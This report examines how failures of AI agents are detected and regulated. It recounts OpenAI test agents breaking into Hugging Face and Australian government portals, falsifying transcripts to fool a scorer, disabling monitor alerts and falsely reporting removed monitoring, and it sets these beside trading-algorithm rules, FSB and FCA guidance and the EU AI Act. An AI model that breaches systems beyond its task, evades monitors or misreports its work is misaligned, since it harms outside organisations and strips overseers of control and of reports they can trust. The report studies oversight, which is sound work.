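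Of the 84 days between the break-in and the email, OpenAI was unaware of the problem for up to 55 and knew about it without reporting it for at least 29. Real-time monitoring could have led to earlier discovery, but only a faster decision to notify could have shortened the reporting delay. The delay mattered even though the agent had stopped, because the portal stayed online with the same weakness for about five weeks after OpenAI documented it, and somebody else could have used it.

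Early accounts of the damage were also incomplete. In September, Australian ministers said the agents had visited three other government sites and seen only public information there. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, and that some of this data was not public.

### What the monitors missed

In July, OpenAI relied heavily on a security tool that looked for suspicious network and account activity in its research systems. The company also had AI models that read other models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it had used them mainly to monitor agents doing internal coding work and less for training and tests. The filters that block dangerous requests from customers were off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them.

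This arrangement made alerts hard to interpret. Staff might expect some suspicious network activity in a hacking test, though it would be alarming from an agent that writes letters for a bank. To tell expected activity from a real incident, a monitor needs to know which targets the agent is allowed to attack.

OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested some of the recorded runs with its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before the agent makes them. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of those runs.

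These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own replays of an incident it already understood, and it gave no false-alarm rate. An alert more than a day before the break-in would still have come after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. It would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents.

The agents also tried to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate tool-use records changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both findings can be true if they concern different records. Either way, a deployer would be wise to keep its main record of a run where the agent can't change it.

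### What the developers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It let other work restart case by case, with monitoring, review and restricted network access.

OpenAI then extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models, with the goal of covering all work in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

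Under this rule, staff who get a severe alert they can't explain need a reason to continue. On 27 June, they continued because they saw no need to stop. An hour would probably have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines. But when OpenAI published the plan in August, it was still developing some important parts, including a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

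Some evidence suggests that detection has become faster. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unintended way. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours, much sooner than the previous 84 days, although the alarm evidently did not prevent the break-in.

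Two cases in early October were more worrying because they involved the monitoring itself. *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that one agent switched off a monitor's alerts after misreading an instruction, and another removed monitoring from some code and then gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI noticed both cases the same day, but neither reached the severity level that would have stopped the work automatically. OpenAI has since set its auto-review system to stop attempts to disable monitoring. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that when OpenAI disclosed the cases on 20 October, it said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour.

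OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor for customers' agents. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions without holding each action back, and it can stop a conversation. Because the monitor can miss problems, OpenAI tells customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

AI companies have also responded by searching old records. In October, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review covers agent tests back to November 2025. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar break-ins at Australian government sites and told the Australian inquiry it had found none.

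In September, OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that covers failures like those of July would need evidence on how reliably monitors detect an agent leaving its sandbox and how quickly people then stop it.

### What companies choose to disclose

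The German-language wiki incident shows how much a company's classification of an incident can matter. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the dormant wiki, and the company confirmed the activity in September, after outside researchers had reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but had treated the wiki posts as another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks.

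OpenAI then adopted a disclosure framework and published its first six reports under it. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the reports on 17 September. An Australian official's email from the next day gives the framework's deadlines as six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare break-in for over a month, but the public first heard of it a week later, from the Australian government.

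Outside investigators can correct a company's account to some extent. OpenAI says its agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because protecting the answers better would not remove an agent's incentive to study the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. Because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for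 independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and acknowledges that these investigations could take weeks or months.

These cases can't show how often agents fail. OpenAI accounts for most of the table, but it has also spent heavily on searching its records, so a company with fewer known incidents may have looked less. The known lags probably understate the typical delay, since the table omits failures that nobody has discovered yet. Most of the agents were being tested without the usual safeguards, so the failure rate for a bank's or hospital's agents could be quite different.

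Australia's government intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require companies to report breaches and create a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the Medicare case. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

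According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, and the government did not publish the review's findings. The government has not yet said how long companies would have to report. If the deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, it could shorten delays like the 29 days before OpenAI's email, but not the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

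## Financial regulation: trading algorithms and AI agents

In securities trading, firms already have a legal duty to control autonomous software while it runs. Banks and brokers have long used trading algorithms, programs that decide when, where and how much to buy or sell. These programs can't reason about a task as an AI agent can, but like agents, they act faster than people can check. The rules for them are more precise than the guidance financial regulators issued on AI agents in 2026.

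### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

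The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

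Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August, reusing the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work. When orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop.

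The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trading also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

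Several of Knight's systems held evidence of the fault while there was still time to prevent or limit the damage.

| System | Evidence of the fault | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| Automated emails | 97 messages, starting almost an hour and a half before the market opened, mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
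| Order handling | One part of the system registered that the customers' orders were complete | The router did not receive this information |
| Account for unmatched trades | Its position rose far above a $2 million limit | The limit had no automatic link to the router |
| Position monitor | Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened | The monitor sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

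Knight therefore recorded the failure from the start, and its staff noticed something wrong as soon as the market opened. But Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which brought Power Peg back on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version was sound. Staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the problem, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to do so.

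If Knight's router had been set to stop automatically at the $2 million limit, the human response could have mattered much less. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. Even if they grew unevenly, the router would probably have stopped within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

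Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. OpenAI's repairs shortly before the Hugging Face break-in were similarly narrow.

### The US market access rule

Knight's failure also violated SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which had applied to the firm for about a year. The rule covers brokers with access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. A broker is responsible for orders sent to the market under its identification, even when a customer directs the trading.

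As the SEC described the rule in 2013, a broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to:

- block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates;
- ensure that the broker complies with its other regulatory duties.

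The broker must also keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

These are mainly duties to prevent bad orders, so a monitor that shows positions after the trades does not satisfy them. Where the firm puts the control also matters. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but its checks on what the router sent out were inadequate. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it could have revealed the fault. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a check on each tool call just before it takes effect, because a sensible plan can still lead to a bad action.

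The annual certification did little to help. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department had led an assessment that found the firm's controls sufficient. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate without noticing a drafting error, which made it state only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error.

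A company that deploys AI agents could make the same mistake by confirming that its approval steps and kill switches exist without ever testing them against a failing agent.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013) and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss was probably the stronger deterrent for other brokers. When an agent's failures mostly harm outsiders, as in the Medicare break-in, its operator loses less, so a penalty has to provide more of the incentive to prevent failures.

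### Kill functions and five-second alerts in the EU

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The version published in 2017 requires these firms to limit each order's price, value and volume before it goes to the market, and to limit how many messages they send.

While a firm is sending orders, it must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and independent risk staff have this duty. The monitoring system must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

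The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of its trading venues. It must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty algorithm without halting the rest of its business. By contrast, some business platforms for AI agents let a customer stop all its agents but not an individual one.

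At Knight's average pace, the router would have made about 7,000 trades and built up some $12 million in unwanted positions in the first five seconds, a serious error but small compared with $6.65 billion. The deadline applies only to the alert, however, so a firm can meet it and still lose a great deal if nobody acts. The kill function cancels only orders that have not yet led to trades, so it could have prevented most of Knight's trades but not reversed those already made.

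### Why trading suits such rules

An order to buy shares has a few standard fields, such as the stock, the price and the quantity. A control can multiply price by quantity and compare the result with a limit, without judging why the algorithm placed the order. Few of an AI agent's mistakes are this easy to measure. If a bank's onboarding agent sends a refusal letter to the wrong person named Maria Silva, a numerical limit would not catch the mistake.

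Trading algorithms also have to send orders in the format of the exchange that receives them, so a broker can apply the same control to every order. AI agents use many different tools, and the frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records a monitor needs.

In trading, an order also has to pass through a broker and reach a venue, and either can refuse it. By contrast, an agent that works through websites and email may deal with hundreds of organisations that know nothing about its task. A refusal protects a system only if the agent can't get around it, and the Medicare portal's blocks did not stop OpenAI's agent. Ideally, a refusal should also alert somebody.

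Some trading controls would still work for agents. For example, a cap on the number of posts could have limited the German-language wiki incident even if no monitor understood what the agents wrote. The cap would have to cover all the agents together, because hundreds of agents could each stay below an individual limit. The market access rule deals with the same problem by requiring a capital limit for the whole firm as well as for each customer.

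Payments are the agent actions most similar to trading orders. Each has an amount and a recipient, and a bank or payment service can refuse it. The market access rule already covers an agent that trades shares, because the rule depends on the broker's access to the market, regardless of what kind of software produced the order.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

Financial firms also use agents for fraud detection, customer service and office work, where there may be no trading order to check. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents. This included 29% who were only running pilots, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

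The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. On 15 October 2026 it published its final list of 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Four cover governance of the whole institution, and eight cover managing AI systems from selection to use. The practices are voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains that smaller institutions and lower-risk uses may need less extensive safeguards.

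Two of the practices bear directly on failure detection. Firms should regularly test and monitor how their AI systems perform, and maintain effective human oversight. According to the Greek news site Infocom, the final text relates the intensity of oversight to how important and risky a use is, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. These criteria overlap with the Partnership on AI's three factors but add explainability. If a bank can't find out why its agent refused an applicant, an employee has little basis for approving the refusal.

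Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It has dropped a draft suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees".

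Instructing an agent to ask for approval may not be enough. In one FSB case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. If the agent has to recognise when approval is needed, an attacker who manipulates it may also persuade it not to ask. A more reliable design has the payment system or database identify actions that need approval and hold them until an employee approves them. Knight's $2 million limit failed for a similar reason, because nothing in the router enforced it.

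An agent can also stay below a trigger based on amount by splitting a payment. Suppose a bank requires approval for any payment above £10,000, and its agent has to pay a supplier £50,000. The agent could make six smaller payments without approval, and it might do so only because the larger payment did not go through, with no intent to deceive. The market access rule addresses this by applying its limits over short periods as well as to single orders. A bank could likewise require approval once the agent's payments to one recipient exceed £10,000 in a day.

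An agent's risk can also change after the bank has set its triggers. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they get new tools or prompts. Power Peg became dangerous this way after Knight changed a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If the onboarding agent is given a tool to close accounts, the bank should review its triggers before the agent uses it, because a rule about refusal letters won't cover account closures.

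### AI systems that monitor AI agents

Human approval becomes harder to rely on as the number of agents grows. The FSB's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that people can't practically monitor every decision in real time, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, so a firm may need another AI system to help monitor those steps.

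The draft sets out six models of oversight. For agents it favours "human-in-command", in which people set the limits of an agent's autonomy but do not approve each decision. As agents multiply, it expects firms to add AI monitors that alert people when performance falls below a set level or an agent goes outside its limits. The firm and the people responsible remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

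This resembles the division of work in trading, where people set the limits and software applies them. Trading software is more reliable, however, because it can compare an order with a price limit almost without error, while an AI monitor has to interpret what it reads. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues built missed most failures. A bank that replaces human approval with an AI monitor therefore needs to know how many failures the monitor misses, and should keep fixed limits wherever a number is enough.

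The monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses. The FSB's draft warns that if many institutions rely on a few providers of AI models, their systems could behave similarly and amplify a downturn. Similarly, if a single bank uses one model for both the agent and its monitor, a misleading document that fools the agent might fool the monitor too. Using a different model for the monitor could reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

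A case study in the draft suggests a way to keep human approval without asking employees to check everything. A large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day across its payments and digital services. Its AI agent proposes new fraud detection rules, and analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year from a year earlier, although other changes may have contributed.

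One approval here covers every transaction the rule applies to. The onboarding bank could similarly have employees approve standard letters and the conditions for sending them. A mistake in an approved rule would affect many customers, so the bank would still have to monitor the results. It also couldn't approve decisions in advance if they depend on an applicant's unusual circumstances.

The draft recommends stricter controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds: approval by one or two people for transactions above a set value, restricted access to payment systems and a record of every transaction. It also recommends permissions that can change in real time according to the agent's behaviour. A bank could then withdraw an agent's access to payments as soon as a monitor raised an alert, but still let it read files while somebody investigated.

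The proposal is weaker on stopping agents. The consultation response *Stephen T independent response* quotes the draft's statement that overriding or correcting an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". It asks for tested deactivation, on the grounds that examiners should be able to verify such a control. This would bring the guidance closer to the EU's kill functionality. Testing is important because an agent may have started other agents or left a task half finished, and a bank needs to find that out before an emergency.

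The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together securities regulators, reported in May 2026 that some of its members were also trying out AI systems that assess other AI systems. The Asian Banker reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, considered longer-running agents not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. For some tasks, a bank's most sensible control for now may therefore be to keep the agent's runs short.

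### The UK regulator's position

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a web page dated 24 November 2026. The page addresses regulated financial firms, as well as technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents for financial services. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale.

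The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if another company supplied the AI system. A firm should be able to show that it understands how autonomous its systems are, what risks they create, and which controls it needs to manage those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA also points to the Consumer Duty, an existing rule that requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers.

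The page therefore has more force than the FSB's practices, although both are guidance. If the onboarding agent refused one Maria Silva because of the other's debts, the bank could not defend itself by blaming the software company. It would have to explain why it had not prevented a foreseeable mix-up between two applicants with the same name.

Making the bank responsible also gives it a reason to demand traces and stop functions from its supplier. A large bank can refuse to sign a contract without them, but a small lender may have to accept the standard product. The lender would then be responsible for an agent it could not properly monitor, unless it decided not to use the agent.

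Holding managers personally responsible can encourage them to ask better questions, but Knight's chief executive had to certify the firm's controls personally and still signed a defective certificate. A senior manager at a bank would learn more from watching the agent being stopped in a test than from reading that a stop function exists.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for their customers' own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent is allowed to do. This is harder than monitoring the bank's own agent, because the bank sees only the requests the customer's agent sends and has no record of the steps that led to them. A request to transfer £5,000 looks the same whether the customer asked for it or the agent misread an email.

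Firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A bank that refused such payments, or accepted them only up to a limit, would act as a gatekeeper, much as a broker does in the stock market. But the bank would have to recognise the agent to refuse or limit its payments, and some agents appear to websites as ordinary browsers.

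Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation if their agents provide payment services, credit broking or financial advice, whatever the companies call themselves. Some developers could therefore come directly under financial regulation, while others would remain outside it because their software only supports a regulated firm. The FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services where necessary.

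### Trading rules and agent guidance compared

| Question | Trading rules in the US and EU | FSB and FCA guidance on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor? | Brokers with market access; in the EU, investment firms that trade by algorithm | The financial institution that uses the agent, even if a supplier built it |
| What must they detect? | Orders beyond limits on price, size, credit or capital; duplicates; in the EU, signs of disorderly trading | Poor performance, and whatever conditions the firm has chosen as triggers for approval |
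| How fast? | Before the order reaches the market; in the EU, also an alert within five seconds | Before the action, if it meets a trigger; the FCA also expects controls that work in real time |
| Whom must they tell? | The firm's own staff; US examiners can inspect the written description of the controls | The person who has to approve the action |
| What follows if they do not comply? | Penalties and orders from a regulator | Nothing directly under the FSB's practices; the FCA can enforce the binding rules to which its guidance refers |

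The trading rules also leave firms a lot of discretion. The market access rule doesn't set how much capital a broker can put at risk, and "reasonably designed" is hardly more precise than "risk-based". But the rule specifies which quantities the broker must limit and requires that orders exceeding those limits be blocked. After Knight's failure, the SEC could therefore identify the missing control and penalise the firm. It would be harder to show that a bank had breached guidance that let it choose its own triggers.

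Regulators could apply the more precise approach to agents' payments first. They could require per-payment and daily limits enforced by the payment system, a deadline for alerts, and a tested way to cancel pending payments. Letters, credit decisions and customer service would need a different approach, because monitoring them requires interpreting their content.

The FSB's practices may gain force without becoming law. The law firm Skadden predicted in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which comments on the June draft, that the practices would probably influence supervision because they combine expectations that major financial regulators already share. If supervisors start asking banks for their approval triggers during inspections, a bank without any will have to explain why, even though the FSB can't penalise it.

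## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI across industries, has been in force since August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Some of them concern failure detection, including duties to keep logs, let people stop a system and report serious incidents. But these duties apply only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, and companies will not have to meet them until December 2027 at the earliest. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments also called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

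The Act does not define AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice by lawmakers, who wanted a definition of "AI system" that would outlast particular designs. The definition covers machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that sends emails or edits databases fits this definition, so its developer has to work out which of the Act's duties apply.

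### Duties for high-risk systems

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risky situations, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer.

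The Act leaves open what an agent's log should contain. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log for an agent's session, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that it requires outcomes such as traceability but no particular architecture. A log that held only an agent's final recommendation would probably not comply, because nobody could use it to find the step that went wrong. But two providers could both comply and still keep logs so different that no single monitor could read both.

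Six months may also be too short for failures that nobody notices at first. In October 2026, OpenAI reviewed old agent tests going back to November 2025. If the company had deleted its logs after six months, it would have lost the records for about half of that period.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring real-time failure detection. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must then halt in a safe state. This requires more than cutting an agent off, because an agent stopped after closing a customer's old account but before opening the new one would leave the customer without an account.

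Article 14 relies on a person to detect failures. It doesn't require an automated monitor, and it sets no deadline for alerts, whereas the EU's trading rules require them within five seconds. Since agents act faster than people can check, a provider may in practice need an automated monitor to make the oversight effective. The Act gives this reading some support, because it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

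Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system by following the provider's instructions for use. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Monitoring therefore depends heavily on the instructions. If they don't explain what abnormal behaviour looks like, the deployer's staff may not recognise it.

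Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, for as long as the system is in use. A provider can compare data from many customers, so it may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone, such as agents making the same mistake with one type of document. But the provider depends partly on deployers for this data, and a deployer with confidential records may not want to share them.

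Finally, Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. The Act's definition, which the amendments left alone, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
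- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

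The 15-day period starts with awareness of an incident, so the deadline does not limit how long detection takes. Providers still have a reason to want their customers to report incidents quickly, because the period may start when a deployer notices an incident, even if the provider has not.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Or its intended use can fall within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and essential services.

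Neither test depends on how autonomous the system is. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may use the same model and call tools in the same way, but the first is high-risk and the second only has to meet transparency rules.

An AI system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider therefore has some influence over how its system is classified. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the definition of intended purpose did not change in July.

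A provider can also argue that a system within Annex III does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself but must document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because customers can use the same product to book travel and to rank job applicants. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that, under this draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials otherwise suggest such uses are feasible.

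Nannini and colleagues write that a company running a platform for building agents can either block high-risk uses by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest duties it can foresee. The July amendments make the first option more attractive. If a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes its provider, and the original provider must normally help by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The customer would then have to monitor an agent with little information about how it fails.

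### A credit agent and a coding agent

Suppose one company sells lenders an agent that reads an applicant's bank statements, queries a credit agency and recommends whether to lend. Another sells an agent that writes code, tests it and installs it on customers' live systems. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud, so the credit agent is high-risk. It can't use the exception for minor tasks because evaluating someone's finances is a form of profiling. Annex III does not mention software development.

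| Question | Credit agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor? | The provider and the lender | Nobody, under the high-risk rules |
| What must they detect? | Anomalies, malfunctions, risks to people and serious incidents | Nothing specified |
| How fast? | No limit on detection; a report within 15 days of awareness, or sooner for the gravest incidents | No limit |
| Whom must they tell? | Each other and the national authority, usually the financial supervisor if the lender is a bank | Nobody about failures; users must know they are dealing with an AI system |
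| What follows if they do not comply? | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of most of these duties | The same maximum, but only for breaches of the transparency rules |

The coding agent could easily do more damage in a single step than the credit agent. It can delete a database, as Replit's did in 2025, whereas the credit agent only reads files and makes a recommendation that an employee can reject. The coding agent would need stronger detection under the Partnership on AI's three factors, because its actions are less reversible and its design is less constrained. Of the three factors, only stakes has a clear counterpart in the Act's categories.

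There is a case for the Act's approach. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a wrongly refused loan affects a person who did not choose the agent and may never learn how it works. A company that gives a coding agent access to its live systems can take precautions, such as keeping backups and negotiating a contract. This argument is weaker if those systems include a hospital's database or the records of thousands of customers, who did not choose the agent either.

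A coding agent can be high-risk if its purpose is to act as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network. Under the July amendments, systems that only serve efficiency, automation or convenience no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that updates the software controlling the grid could therefore be high-risk, but one that updates a power company's billing website probably would not be.

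Other EU laws may fill part of the gap. Nannini and colleagues point to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, for agents whose code goes into such products. Operators of essential services also have duties under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. These laws concern the security of products and networks, so they may not cover an agent that uses its authorised access to make a bad change.

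For banks, the Act adds less to the credit agent's monitoring than the table suggests. Under Article 26, a bank that already has to follow EU rules on internal governance meets its duty to monitor the system by complying with those rules. The quality of its monitoring may then depend mainly on its financial supervisor. This exception does not apply to the software company that built the agent.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

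Most agents run on a general-purpose model, often from another company, and the Act puts separate duties on the model's developer. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation.

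Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. *Regulating AI Agents* lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must test a model with tools and as part of a larger system, because it may behave differently when it can act over many steps. They must also consider whether it could collude with other AI systems. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity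 breach involving the model.

The recitals of the July regulation state that codes of practice do not create a presumption that a developer meets the Act's requirements, although *Regulating AI Agents* describes compliance with the code as creating one. Developers can still rely on an adequate code to show that they comply with the Act.

These duties do little for the coding agent's customers. Article 55 would require the model's developer to find out whether the model can break into servers, but it would not require anyone to watch a particular agent install an update or to stop the agent when the update fails.

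### Tests inside a developer

Most known incidents of 2026 happened in training or tests, where the Act's coverage is weakest. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development.

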